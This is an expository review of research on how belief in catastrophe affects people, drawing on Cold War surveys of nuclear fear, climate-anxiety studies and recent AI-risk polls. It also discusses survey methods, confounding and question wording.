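# How belief in a coming catastrophe affects people: evidence from nuclear fear, climate anxiety and AI risk

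## The question, the terms and the kinds of study

Psychologists and pollsters began to study how people live with the prospect of catastrophe soon after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. The question is how people are affected by the belief that nuclear war, climate change or artificial intelligence (AI) may end the world they know. The belief might ruin their sleep, push them into useful work or have no noticeable effect. People who warn the public need to know which, because a warning that frightens people into giving up does more harm than good.

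Some of the catastrophes people fear are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Others would kill millions but leave a world that could recover. The psychological effects depend more on what the person expects than on what experts expect. Someone who is sure that a nuclear war would kill everyone lives with a belief in extinction, whether or not they are right.

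The three threats differ in ways that may well affect how people respond. A nuclear war could start and finish in a day, and a few governments would decide whether to fight it. Climate change unfolds over decades, and nearly every household adds to it. People know from Hiroshima's survivors and photographs what a nuclear attack does, but no AI catastrophe on that scale has happened yet. If people respond to all three threats in much the same way, the response probably depends more on human psychology than on the particular threat. That possibility is the main reason to read forty-year-old research on nuclear war alongside recent polls on AI.

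### Likelihood, worry, distress and action

Studies often conflate four things that need separate names. Judging a catastrophe likely means only estimating its probability. Worry, or concern, means thinking of the threat as serious and troubling. Anxiety is distress about the threat that affects a person's mood, body, sleep or daily functioning. Action is anything a person does because of the threat.

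Ruth, an invented example, is a bookkeeper who has read a good deal about AI. She puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in her lifetime at one in five, and she would sincerely tell a pollster that she was very concerned. But she sleeps well, enjoys her work and has never written to a politician.

Two years later Ruth has a baby. Her estimate is still one in five, but she is now distressed, lying awake at three in the morning and crying at the news. Then a friend takes her to a campaign group, and she spends her Saturday mornings writing letters to her member of parliament. Her sleep recovers, perhaps because of the letters, the company, or the baby starting to sleep too. A pollster who called at any of these three points would get the same two answers, one in five and very concerned, and would not know that anything had changed.

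Social psychologists usually divide people's responses into beliefs, feelings and actions. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than 50 studies, uses this division and counts support for a nuclear freeze (a halt to the arms build-up) as a feeling, though another researcher might call it an opinion. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) adds knowledge as a fourth category. It also adopts a definition of worry as "distress or agitation" about a coming event, and by that definition Ruth was not worried at all when the pollster first rang. Polls mostly record worry in a looser sense, and a reader who mistakes it for distress will conclude that most of the population is suffering.

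Fiske counts both political activity and survival activity as action, so writing to a senator and stocking a shelter are both responses to nuclear war, though only the letter could help prevent one. Ruth might have moved to the countryside, or stopped paying into her pension. Whether she does anything useful may also depend on efficacy, the belief that an action would work and that one can take it, alone (personal efficacy) or with others (collective efficacy).

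### Three bodies of research

Nuclear fear here means worry or anxiety about nuclear war, as measured in surveys from the 1960s to the 1990s. It has the longest research record of the three. Beardslee's *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (1986) reports that most research on young people appeared either in the early 1960s or after 1980. Beardslee and the psychiatrist John Mack began the later period of research in 1978 with a questionnaire for high-school students in the Boston area. Boyer's *From Activism to Apathy* describes the American public as also largely passive about nuclear weapons between the two periods, from 1963 to the late 1970s.

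Interest faded again when the Cold War ended. Kause and colleagues note that the last major reviews are more than three decades old. Their search found 256 suitable articles published since the Cold War, most by researchers working separately, and a recent revival of interest. They left out work on clinical mental health, so their review does not cover harm to wellbeing.

Climate anxiety, meaning worry or anxiety about climate change, became a large subject of research only in the last decade or so, and scales differ in how they measure it. *Emotional climate*, a count of publications on climate emotions, found 12 papers from 2010 and 331 from 2023, with a marked rise from 2019. For a while, the number of studies grew faster than their quality. *Eco-anxiety in children* reviewed 18 articles on how awareness of climate change affects children's mental health. Of these, 60 percent appeared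 after 2016, 44 percent were surveys taken at a single time, and none used inferential statistics, the tests that help separate a real pattern from chance.

Most research on belief in an AI catastrophe has appeared since 2023. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, by the polling company YouGov, for example, compares figures from 2026 with figures from 2023. A study that began in 2023 has followed its participants for three years at most, which is one reason the older research on nuclear fear and climate anxiety is still useful.

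### What each kind of study can show

Most of the evidence comes from cross-sectional studies, which measure everything at one time and so can't easily show what causes what. Suppose a survey of 1,000 teenagers includes 200 with an anxious temperament, who worry more about everything, including nuclear war, and also sleep worse. Even if worrying about nuclear war had no effect on sleep, the survey would find that the teenagers who worried more about it slept worse.

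| | Worry a lot about nuclear war | Of these, sleep badly | Worry little | Of these, sleep badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious temperament (200) | 120 | 48 (40%) | 80 | 32 (40%) |
| Calm temperament (800) | 160 | 16 (10%) | 640 | 64 (10%) |
| Everyone (1,000) | 280 | 64 (23%) | 720 | 96 (13%) |

Within each temperament, the worriers and the others are equally likely to sleep badly. A researcher who ignored temperament would see only the bottom row, where 23 percent of the worriers sleep badly, compared with 13 percent of the others. Temperament is a confounder here, which means that it affects both the supposed cause (worry) and the supposed effect (bad sleep).

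Studies commonly report such a link as a correlation or an odds ratio. A correlation (r) runs from -1 to 1 and shows how closely two measures move together. Psychologists usually treat 0.1 as small, 0.3 as moderate and 0.5 as large. An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference, about 1.5 is a small difference and anything above 4 is a large one. In the imaginary survey, 64 worriers sleep badly and 216 do not, which gives odds of 0.30. Among the other teenagers, 96 sleep badly and 624 do not, which gives odds of 0.15. The odds ratio is 1.9 but the correlation is only 0.12, so the same result can look stronger or weaker depending on which number a paper reports.

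Researchers who have measured temperament can compare teenagers of similar temperament within each row, which removes the false link. But real questionnaires measure temperament imperfectly, so some anxious teenagers end up in the calm row and part of the false link remains. Adjusting for anxiety can also hide a real effect, if years of worry about the bomb made some of those teenagers anxious. Fiske faced this problem in the 1980s data, where nuclear anxiety was associated with low self-esteem and drug use. She pointed out that fear might make people vulnerable, but that people who were vulnerable for other reasons might equally fix on the bomb.

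A cohort study measures the same people again later, which at least shows what came first. Beardslee called for such studies in 1986. Cohort studies are easy to confuse with surveys that ask new people the same question each time. Jerald Bachman, for instance, surveyed a new class of American high-school seniors each spring from 1976 to 1982. His surveys can show that seniors as a group became more worried, but not what later happened to the worried ones.

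Following the same people over time does not by itself rule out temperament as the explanation, because the same anxious temperament may make a child worry at fourteen and develop insomnia at sixteen. Better analyses compare people with themselves, testing whether they sleep worse in years when they worry more than they usually do. A fixed temperament cannot explain such a pattern, though another event in the same year, such as a divorce, still could. Cohort studies also lose participants, often those in the worst state.

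When a survey happens to run before and after a public event, such as a military crisis or a widely watched film, temperament cannot explain a sudden jump in worry, because a nation's temperament does not change in a week. The jump could still come from other news that week or from a change in who agrees to answer. With a film, worried people may be more likely to watch, so temperament can again confound a comparison of viewers with non-viewers.

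Only a randomized experiment deals with confounders that nobody has thought of. Researchers assign people by chance to read a frightening message or a neutral one, which spreads the anxious people about evenly between the groups. They often report results in standard deviations, which measure how far people typically lie from the average. A difference of 0.2 between groups counts as small and 0.8 as large. A shift of 0.2 would move someone from the middle of a population to above 58 percent of it. Researchers can assign ten minutes of reading and then ask what people intend to do, but they cannot assign a decade of believing that one's children will not grow up. Experiments are therefore good evidence about the effects of messages but poor evidence about how living with such a belief affects people.

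Case reports and long interviews give the closest view of people's lives. They can show that a reaction exists and what it feels like, including things no questionnaire writer would have thought to ask about, but not how common it is. Beardslee describes interviews from which Robert Coles concluded that deep concern about nuclear war was largely confined to children of upper-class parents active in the antinuclear movement, and complains that Coles did not explain how he had chosen the children or how many he had left out. Therapists' reports have a similar problem, since therapists see only people who seek help, and people with an anxious temperament are more likely to do so. Each design has different weaknesses, so a modest finding that appears in several of them deserves more trust than a dramatic one from a single survey.

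### How the question changes the answer

All of these designs, apart from some interviews, rely on people's answers to a question, and the wording can change those answers a lot. An open question such as "What worries you?" leaves respondents to supply the topic, so it measures salience, which is how present an issue is in a person's mind at a given time. A prompted question such as "How worried are you about nuclear war?" raises the issue and then measures what respondents think of it. Before the baby, Ruth would honestly have answered the open question with her mother's health and the mortgage, and a prompted question about AI with "very".

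Beardslee admits that the 1978 study was flawed because its questionnaire dealt only with nuclear matters. The students therefore knew what the investigators were interested in, which may have influenced what they wrote. Later researchers hid the nuclear item in a list of other worries, or asked people what worried them before mentioning war.

The wording of an open question also affects the answers. In 2009, Yeager, Larson and colleagues randomly gave 906 American adults one of four open questions, as reported in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (2011). Of those asked to name the most important problem facing the country today, 1 percent mentioned global warming or the environment. This rose to 7 percent when the question was about the world today and 14 percent when it was about the world in the future. When the question was about the most serious problem the world would face "if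 nothing is done to stop it", 25 percent mentioned global warming or the environment, more than any other issue. Mentions of the economy and unemployment fell from 49 percent to 10 percent over the same four versions. Because the questions were assigned at random, these differences can be attributed to the wording rather than to a change in opinion about the climate.

Polls on AI show the same gap. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In Gallup's monthly series *Most Important Problem*, Americans name the country's main problem in their own words. In September 2026, 1 percent named the advancement of computers and technology, and the share has been no higher in any month since March. Prompting probably accounts for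 much of the difference, but not all of it. Gallup's question is about the country today, and the Yeager experiment shows how much that wording can reduce mentions of a slow or global threat. The timing also differed, as Gallup's September interviews began on the first of the month and the Quinnipiac poll followed a series of public warnings about rogue AI agents.

Open and prompted questions can both produce truthful answers. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested by experiment whether open answers reflect what matters to people and concluded that on balance they do. A threat can dominate open answers when it is on people's minds, as war did when Finnish researchers in the 1980s invited teenagers to list their main fears. But the low figure from an open question and the high figure from a prompted one measure different things, so a comparison between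 nuclear fear, climate anxiety and fear of AI is worth little unless the questions match.

Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers. Understanding Society, a long-running British household survey, asks people whether they agree that climate change is "too far in the future to worry me". *Measuring worries about climate change* (2026) reports an experiment in which a random half of respondents saw "worry about" instead of "worry me". That half reported more worry on average, and most of the difference came from the oldest group. "Worry me" seems to make people think of harm to themselves, and an eighty-year-old can be deeply troubled about 2080 without expecting to live to see it.

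## Cold War surveys of children and teenagers

In the summer of 1962, the psychologist Sibylle Escalona and colleagues in New York began asking children what the world might be like in ten years, how they would like it to be different, and what they would choose if they had three wishes. They worded the questions to avoid suggesting war. *Children's responses to the nuclear war threat* (Escalona, 1964) reported on 311 children aged 10 to 17, of whom 218, or 70 percent, brought up war or peace themselves. The children also mentioned trips to the moon, robots, money and miracle cures. One 12-year-old thought that people might have reached the moon by then, or that there might be "no such thing as a world".

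Richer children mentioned war more often. In the poorest groups 39 percent mentioned it, compared with 62 percent of lower-middle-class children, 77 percent of middle-middle-class children and all of the upper-middle-class children. (The 39 percent leaves out a small group from Harlem, who were the most pessimistic.) But the poor children who mentioned war were at least as gloomy about it as the others. Escalona thought that money, schoolwork, jobs and gangs left poor children less room to think about remote dangers. The private-school pupils also wrote more, sometimes whole essays on disarmament, so part of the gap may come from their fluency in writing rather than from greater fear of war.

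Escalona drew a much stronger conclusion than her questionnaires could support. She was convinced that uncertainty about humanity's future had a "corrosive and malignant influence" on development, even in healthy children. She argued that children learn to be adults by copying adults, and that the adults around them clearly had no solution to the nuclear threat. In her view, adolescents put up with the difficulties of growing up because they expect something good from adulthood, and they lose that expectation if the future looks ruined. She did not measure any of this. She also said that her samples allowed no general conclusions, even about New York, and she collected some of the answers in October and November 1962, around the time of the Cuban missile crisis.

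The psychologist Milton Schwebel ran a separate survey in the same period. Two decades later, The Harvard Crimson linked both projects to the Berlin crisis of 1961 and reported that both had found that children were afraid of nuclear war and many expected one.

Little research followed until 1977, when the American Psychiatric Association set up a task force on the psychological effects of nuclear developments. Its researchers, John Mack and William Beardslee, gave questionnaires to 1,143 high-school students in Boston, Los Angeles and Baltimore between 1978 and 1980. The most striking answers came from the first group, in Boston, who wrote short essays. One student responded to the word "nuclear" with "the world's final demise". Most students were concerned about some aspect of the nuclear threat, and about 40 percent had become aware of it by the age of 12, usually through the media or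 school rather than their parents. Very few had taken an active position on it.

Beardslee and Mack did not choose their schools systematically, though every student filled in the form in each class they surveyed. They also asked only about nuclear matters. Their work could show that some teenagers were thinking about nuclear weapons, but not how many.

### How many were worried

Jerald Bachman of the University of Michigan and his colleagues had a much better survey, which they had designed to study young people's attitudes in general. Each spring they surveyed seniors in about 130 public and private high schools across 48 states, reaching 77 to 85 percent of the students in the classes they chose. The yearly samples ranged from 16,662 to 18,924 students. They asked how often students worried about each of several national problems, including the chance of nuclear war. Beardslee reports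 that the share of boys who worried "often" about nuclear war rose from 7.2 percent in 1976 to 31.2 percent in 1982, while the share who never worried fell from 19.9 to 4.6 percent. Girls' answers changed in much the same way.

Bachman also asked American high school seniors whether "nuclear or biological annihilation" would probably be the fate of all mankind in their lifetime. Most surveys of the time asked only about war, not extinction. Over the same years, ending in 1982, agreement rose from 23.1 to 35.3 percent among boys and from 20.2 to 36.0 percent among girls. Yet most seniors in 1982 also agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again.

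In May 1983, John Goldenring and Ronald Doctor surveyed 913 students aged 11 to 19 in San Jose and Los Angeles, most of them from middle- and lower-income families. To compare nuclear war with other worries, they included it in a list of 20 and asked direct questions about it later, in a separate part of the form. The death of a parent ranked first, bad grades second and nuclear war third, with 58 percent worried or very worried about it. Nuclear war rose to second when students picked their top five worries. In a separate question, 51 percent said they never talked to their parents about nuclear war.

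Teenagers in other countries were at least as worried:

| Survey | Students | How the researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solantaus and colleagues, Finland | 6,851, aged 12 to 18 | Name your three main fears | 81% named war |
| Sommers and colleagues, Toronto, 1984 | Over 1,000, grades 9 to 13 | Name your three greatest worries | 51% named war and peace |
| The same Toronto students | | Rate nine possible worries | 63% rated nuclear war very important |
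| Holmborg and Bergstrom, Sweden | 917, aged 13 to 15 | List of worries adapted from California | 42% called nuclear war their greatest worry |

The Finnish result is the most impressive because Tytti Solantaus and her colleagues did little to prompt it. They mailed young people a 108-item questionnaire on health habits, family and school, and 81 percent replied. An open-ended question asked about their fears, and they answered "war", though in a country bordering the Soviet Union that did not necessarily mean nuclear war. Only about a third named peace among their hopes.

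Daniel Offer and colleagues got a far lower figure from an open question in the United States. They interviewed 356 high-school juniors from the Chicago area in 1983 and 1984 as part of a general study of adolescence. When asked about problems facing the world, about a fifth of the students voiced concern about nuclear issues, a category that included nuclear energy. The two studies asked different questions, so the gap between 20 and 81 percent doesn't show only a difference between Chicago and Finland. Listing three fears gives a topic three chances to be mentioned, and a question about the world's problems invites different answers from a question about one's own fears.

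Distress was much rarer than worry. In Toronto, 8 percent of students reported fear or anxiety about nuclear war almost every day, and 24 percent felt it at least once or twice a week. In Finland, only a small group said that the threat affected their daily functioning. However, 16 percent of the Toronto students said they had sought counselling or advice at school about nuclear war. Talking to a teacher would presumably count as advice, but the figure still suggests that more than a few students were troubled.

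Many more teenagers thought nuclear war was likely than lost sleep over it. In 1984, Gallup interviewed a nationally representative sample of 514 Americans aged 13 to 18. Fifteen percent thought a nuclear war was very likely in their lifetimes, and another 51 percent thought it somewhat likely. Half said the possibility had influenced their plans for the future, and a quarter called that influence serious. *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues*, a survey of 10,720 high-school students in New Jersey, found that a fifth expected to die in a nuclear blast.

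Lisa Goodman, Mack, Beardslee and a colleague interviewed 31 teenagers around Boston, once each, to learn how they experienced the threat of nuclear war. Peace Magazine's *Dealing With Nuclear Anxieties In Children* dates the interviews to 1982 and gives the ages as 14 to 19. All 31 said that nuclear weapons affected their lives every day, though some tried not to dwell on them and others worried constantly. Some planned to leave the cities, and a few had decided not to have children. One described a feeling "like being in a tunnel and having to fight and nothing is around you". Most thought that some nuclear weapons were necessary, and few wanted the United States to disarm alone. The sample was small and came from one metropolitan area, and the interviewers wanted to hear about the bomb, so the study cannot show how common these responses were.

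In 1983 the American psychiatrist Eric Chivian and his associates, working with Soviet physicians, collected 293 questionnaires from children at two summer camps run by the Pioneers, the Soviet youth organisation. Almost 90 percent of the children found the prospect of nuclear war disturbing or very disturbing, and they were more pessimistic than American children about surviving one. But 75 percent felt positive about the chances of preventing it, compared with 25 percent of the Americans. The Soviet children had learned about nuclear war earlier, knew more about it and seemed to discuss it more at home. Virtually all of them had also taken part in official peace education, and one of the camps was for children whom the authorities had selected as outstanding. They may have been hopeful because adults had given them something to do, or they may have known what a good Pioneer was supposed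 to tell foreign visitors, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

### When the tension eased

Bachman's team kept asking its question after the Cold War ended. *High school seniors reporting that they worry about selected social problems*, in the *Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics* (1996), gives the share who worried "often" or "sometimes" about each problem. The figures come from about 2,500 to 3,400 students a year.

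| Worried often or sometimes about | 1984 | 1986 | 1989 | 1992 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 69.4% | 69.1% | 52.4% | 33.4% | 21.6% |
| Pollution | 49.1% | 44.2% | 55.9% | 71.9% | 62.9% |
| Crime and violence | 83.9% | 79.4% | 86.3% | 91.6% | 90.1% |

Worry about nuclear war had fallen by more than two-thirds within ten years. Worry about crime and pollution rose, so the students had not become less worried in general. The decline began before the Soviet Union collapsed. The sharpest early drop, from 69.1 to 58.3 percent, came between the spring of 1986 and the spring of 1987, before the superpowers signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles that December. Crime outranked nuclear war throughout, even in the tense year of 1984. Surveys limited to nuclear fear could not have shown this.

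Many seniors in the early 1980s expected catastrophe, and a few years of better news were enough to make the next classes worry about something else. The figures don't quite show that this kind of fear goes away by itself, because each year's seniors were new people. The worried seniors of 1982 may have carried the worry into their thirties.

*High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984*, a paper based on Bachman's surveys, concluded that young people had not become fatalistic and tended to see nuclear war as possible but not imminent. It therefore suggested that campaigners might do better to argue that war could come soon than to dwell on how terrible it would be, but it did not test this advice.

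Teenagers' belief that nuclear war was likely lasted longer than their worry about it. Lyons (2003), in *Teen Views on War, Military Service*, reported a Gallup survey in which 19 percent of American teenagers thought nuclear war very likely and 47 percent somewhat likely. The total, 66 percent, was the same as Gallup's in 1984. The prospect of an invasion of Iraq may partly explain the later figure. Lyons described the 66 percent as teenagers who "feel threatened", but they had only estimated how likely a war was. The evidence from the 1996 seniors suggests that teenagers can think nuclear war likely without worrying much about it.

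### Why worry went with both good and bad adjustment

Several researchers found that the teenagers most frightened of the bomb were doing better than others, the opposite of what we would expect if the fear harmed them. In California the most worried students scored significantly better on measures of self-esteem and adjustment. They were also more hopeful that war could be prevented and had talked about it more with their parents. Goldenring and Doctor found the same pattern in a second sample of 250 suburban students. In Finland, young people who were confident that they could help to prevent war were more anxious about it than those who saw no possibility of change. In Toronto, students who felt fear every day thought more about their own futures and were more likely to believe that they had some political influence, although most students there thought they had no influence over a nuclear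 attack. The students who reported no fear were the most helpless and the least interested in planning their lives.

By contrast, the psychologist Michael Newcomb found that young adults who scored high on his scale of nuclear anxiety tended to be more depressed, feel more powerless, use more drugs, and find less purpose and satisfaction in life. In *A Legacy of Insecurity, a Reservoir of Hope*, Dean Rudoy (1985) reported mixed results from 270 volunteers in the high schools of Oshkosh, Wisconsin. The students who felt most threatened were more pessimistic about the future and more sceptical that activism could work, but most of the sample had confidence in political action and looked forward eagerly to their own lives. Offer's team in Chicago found that students who raised nuclear issues did not differ from the rest in coping ability, drug abuse or delinquency.

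Separating worry from hopelessness resolves much of the contradiction. Greg Diamond and Bachman did this with the national data for 1975 to 1984, and Powell (2023) gives their definitions in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*. Students high in "nuclear concern" worried often about the risk of nuclear war, while those high in "nuclear despair" thought that annihilation was likely and that the human race would probably not survive. *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* reports a very low correlation between the two.

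Concern correlated with interest in government, worry about other social issues and the belief that one can influence politics. Despair correlated with low self-esteem, political alienation, "acting out" and signs of poor mental health. Powell quotes the finding that students high in despair were more likely to feel worthless and dissatisfied with life.

Two invented seniors show how this could confuse a researcher. Daniel reads the newspaper, worries about nuclear war several times a week and thinks the superpowers will probably avoid one. Karen hardly ever thinks about nuclear war, but she agrees with a questionnaire item saying that annihilation is coming, much as she would agree that most things turn out badly. Daniel scores high on concern and Karen on despair. A "nuclear anxiety" scale that adds concern and despair together gives them the same total, and whether that total correlates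 with political interest or with low self-esteem depends on which items carry more weight.

The conflicting studies mostly fit this pattern. The California students rated how much they worried, which is close to concern. Newcomb's scale covered fear for the future as well as concern about nuclear weapons. Rudoy's "threatened" students found war frightening and also thought it probable and unsurvivable, so their pessimism about the future is not surprising.

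The Toronto results fit less well. Fear or anxiety almost every day seems to be more than an interest in public affairs, yet the students who reported it felt more able to influence politics than the others did. But they were only 8 percent of a thousand students, or about 80 people, and they were younger and poorer than the rest, so the comparison is fragile.

These studies were all cross-sectional, so they don't show that worry did teenagers any good or that despair about the bomb harmed them. A talkative sixteen-year-old with attentive parents will probably hear more about the arms race and also have higher self-esteem, whether or not worry contributes to it. An unhappy student may agree with any gloomy statement on a form. The Finnish result also suggests that people may let themselves think about a threat only if they believe they can do something about it, in which case a sense of influence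 would lead to worry rather than follow from it. Beardslee rightly concluded only that being informed and aware was not "maladaptive" and might go with good functioning.

The distinction between fear and hopelessness weakens one of Beardslee's own arguments. He thought that young Americans were withdrawing from politics partly because the nuclear threat frightened them and seemed impossible to influence. Diamond and Bachman's data suggest that frightened students were, if anything, more interested in politics, while students without hope kept away from it.

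### Were researchers and teachers creating the fear?

The most prominent sceptic was Robert Coles, a Harvard psychiatrist who was writing a book on the moral lives of children. He told The Harvard Crimson that he had interviewed about 100 children 25 to 30 times each, another 200 about five times each, and some 35 teachers. He distrusted questionnaires, and complained that reporters and social scientists talked to children the morning after a television film about nuclear war, heard that they were frightened and believed it. Coles wanted to know which children were frightened, and how much the bomb mattered to them compared with everything else in their lives. Pueblo children in New Mexico talked to him about their distrust of the white world, and Black children in Roxbury, a poor district of Boston, talked about drugs, drink and a future without work. He concluded from these conversations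 that worry about the bomb was largely confined to the children of well-off activists.

Fear of nuclear war was not confined to white, well-off or activist families. In Bachman's 1982 survey, 46 percent of black seniors expected annihilation in their lifetime, compared with 34 percent of white seniors, and students not planning to go to college were consistently more pessimistic than those who were. The New Jersey researchers got similar answers across economic backgrounds. In Toronto, the students who felt fear daily came from poorer families on average, and their parents were no more likely than other parents to have been active on the issue.

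But Coles had a better point about salience, because a prompted question cannot show whether a boy in Roxbury would have thought of nuclear war on his own. Escalona's open questions could, and twenty years before Coles she had found the class gradient he described, with 39 percent of the poorest children and all of the richest mentioning nuclear war. The main evidence against generalizing this pattern comes from Finland, where young people of all social classes named war among their fears without prompting. Coles also observed that worried children carry on with their ordinary lives, and nothing in the surveys contradicts him.

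Joseph Adelson and Chester Finn made a harsher charge, which Commentary's *The Scandal of Peace Education* summarises and endorses. They held that amateurs in survey research had done most of the studies, and that even the exceptions combined poor methods with an open political purpose. The charge of amateurism is true of much of the material. A senior at Newton North High School in Massachusetts surveyed 950 schoolmates, and a physician in Akron, Ohio, surveyed more than 700 students. An eighth-grader in Iowa City polled 370 classmates and found that 75 percent thought about nuclear war often or always. Bachman's finding that 31 percent of boys worried often is a useful corrective, although the wording and the ages were different.

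Kause and colleagues recall that Fiske, reviewing the field at the time, also wanted representative samples instead of convenience samples. But Bachman, Gallup and the Finnish team already had representative samples, and their figures are the main evidence that worry was widespread. Even Crisis Magazine's *The Children Against Nukes*, which accused adults of terrorising and propagandising children, accepted Bachman's numbers.

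The researchers had political motives and did little to hide them. Escalona wrote that studying children's feelings about the bomb was like reassuring the children in a burning house instead of putting out the fire, and that a professional's first duty was social action to prevent war. Mack wanted to change American defence policy. The Harvard Crimson thought the goal reasonable but objected to many activists' argument that people who seemed untroubled were in "denial" or suffering from psychic numbing, the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's term for shutting off feeling in the face of mass death. The objection is a good one, because if fear is evidence that the bomb is harming children and calm is evidence of deeper harm, no survey could count against the claim.

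Researchers' motives influenced the figures less than critics supposed. Bachman's nuclear results first appeared in a study of young people's views on the military and the draft, and Offer was studying normal adolescence. In the national data, students who worried about nuclear war were more likely to oppose unilateral disarmament, so they were not obvious recruits for the peace movement. Bias is easier to find in some researchers' interpretations of the numbers.

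Adelson and Finn also worried that schools were producing the fear they offered to treat. Their main example in Commentary was *Choices*, a course for junior-high-school students published in 1983 by the National Education Association, the country's largest teachers' union. In the first lesson, students looked at a picture of a mushroom cloud, listened to accounts of Hiroshima and listed their feelings. In a later exercise, they could draw rings on a map of their own city to show how far a one-megaton bomb would cause destruction. *Choices* warned teachers that parts of the unit were disturbing and encouraged them to admit their own fears to the class.

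*Indoctrinating Children with Fear and Pacifism*, a column by the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, printed letters from 10-to-12-year-olds in the Chicago area whose teachers had assigned a novel about nuclear war. One child hoped that such a war would not happen "because I haven't gotten past 14 yet". Schlafly presumably chose the most upsetting letters, but the novel probably did upset some children.

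The timing suggests that such lessons did not cause the national rise in fear. Commentary itself dates the start of the campaign in schools to the autumn of 1982. Bachman's class of 1982 had filled in its questionnaires in the spring of that year, and by then the share of boys who worried often had already quadrupled. In the following years, about fifty teaching guides appeared, and several cities and at least one state made the subject compulsory, but worry among seniors fell.

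The national average could fall even if some classes of twelve-year-olds were frightened, and nobody ran the experiment that would settle the question by choosing at random which classes got lessons about nuclear war. *Problematic Aspects of Nuclear Education* (Tizard, 1984) objected to the lessons on educational rather than political grounds. Advocates seemed to assume that it would be enough to give children more knowledge and arouse the right amount of concern. Barbara Tizard, a psychologist, thought that both steps raised problems, and that advocates had neglected other influences that strongly affected whether children could think critically about nuclear war.

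Mack went furthest in claiming harm. In his 1983 introduction to *Choices*, he told teachers that recent studies had demonstrated a "significantly adverse impact" on the emotional lives of young people. His collaborator Beardslee contradicted him in 1986, writing that no study had shown the nuclear threat to cause serious psychological illness in children or adolescents, and that no large study had tried to find out. Beardslee knew of individual case reports of distress, some of them compelling, and of many young people who said that the worry affected them. Nobody had studied whether it changed what they did. More than twenty years after Escalona wrote of a malignant influence on normal children, researchers had many figures on how often teenagers worried but almost none on what happened to them afterwards. A Finnish study, *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*,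 later addressed this gap by following adolescents for five years.

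## Why most adults feared nuclear war and did nothing

In the early 1980s most American adults told pollsters that they would probably not survive a nuclear war, but they carried on with their lives. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), Jonathan Schell described a "peculiar failure of response" in which hundreds of millions of people acknowledged a threat to their existence and did nothing about it.

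Fiske, a social psychologist, reviewed studies from 1945 to the mid-1980s of how adults responded to the threat of nuclear war. People thought a nuclear war was quite possible but usually not likely. Respondents in a Pittsburgh survey on average put the chance of one in their lifetime at one in three, and those in a Chicago survey put it at one in two. In a national Gallup survey, about half called nuclear war very or fairly unlikely and a quarter called it fairly likely.

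The share of people who rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor rose from about 40 percent in the 1950s to about 70 percent in 1983. In the early 1950s, 68 percent thought the military would protect them completely or at least prevent heavy damage, and people talked about the food shortages and low morale that might follow an attack. By the 1980s, most did not expect to survive one. In telephone interviews, respondents described ruin in general terms ("Everything in the world. All the beautiful things will be gone") and said more about buildings and landscapes than about people, whereas Hiroshima's survivors talk almost entirely about human misery.

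Asked what emotions nuclear war brought to mind, people mentioned fear, terror and worry, but most seldom thought about it. As many as 77 percent supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, with little difference by sex, age or income. Hardly any of them wrote a letter, signed a petition or gave money to a campaign.

Fiske's typical American combines the most common answers to different questions, often from different surveys. The majorities who expected to die and who seldom worried were so large that they must have overlapped a good deal, but they were not necessarily the same people.

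She compared this typical citizen to a friend of hers who had cancer and a one-in-three chance of dying of it. The friend understood the diagnosis but imagined her death in the abstract, and talked more about missing the city than about missing people. She believed she couldn't change the odds. She said she was afraid if someone asked, and she wanted effective treatment, but she rarely worried, sought no support and joined no organisation. Some called her brave, and others said she was denying reality.

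The story shows how easily the same behaviour can be described either way. It is a poorer guide to how upset we should expect people to be, because Fiske herself says that most people, unlike her friend, would be considerably upset by such a diagnosis. The nuclear threat also differed from a diagnosis in that everyone shared it. Shlomo Breznitz, in *Hope and the Denial of Stress in the Nuclear Age* (1986), a reply to Fiske and other researchers, thought that this made the threat easier to ignore, because nobody was worse off than their neighbours.

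### Numbness, helplessness, inattention or good sense

Lifton studied Hiroshima survivors before he turned to Americans who had never seen a nuclear explosion. He argued that people fear nuclear war but cannot bear the fear, so they shut it out and lose some of their capacity to feel or act. He called this psychic numbing. The subtitle of his 1982 article *Beyond psychic numbing*, "a call to awareness", suggests that he saw awareness as the remedy.

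The communication researchers Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti agreed that people had become numb to the nuclear threat but doubted that frightening them would help. In *Scared stiff*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1986, they argued that someone who denies being in a burning house will only become more numb if we keep describing the fire. They thought that a little numbing was useful, and that only too much of it paralysed people. Helen Caldicott, a paediatrician whose speeches about the effects of a nuclear attack had recruited thousands of activists, said of nuclear war: "Most of the time I don't think about it." But if Caldicott also put the bomb out of her mind most of the time, not thinking about it can't by itself explain why other people did nothing, and nobody had a way to measure how much numbing was too much.

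Breznitz, a psychologist at Haifa University, offered a more careful argument for hidden fear. Adolescents worried more than adults did. People learn nothing between sixteen and thirty that makes nuclear war less dangerous, so he reasoned that adults must be actively suppressing the worry. In his account, people first deny that the danger concerns them, then that it is urgent, then that it would overwhelm them. When the evidence makes all three denials impossible to sustain, they deny responsibility and say that nothing they do would change anything. He thought that most of the world's informed citizens had reached this last stage, and that telling them more about the horrors would only make them stop listening.

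However, surveys taken at one time cannot show that worried teenagers became calm adults. Fiske suspected that adults might be less willing than students to report distress. Adults also had mortgages and children to think about, and some had seen the Cuban missile crisis pass.

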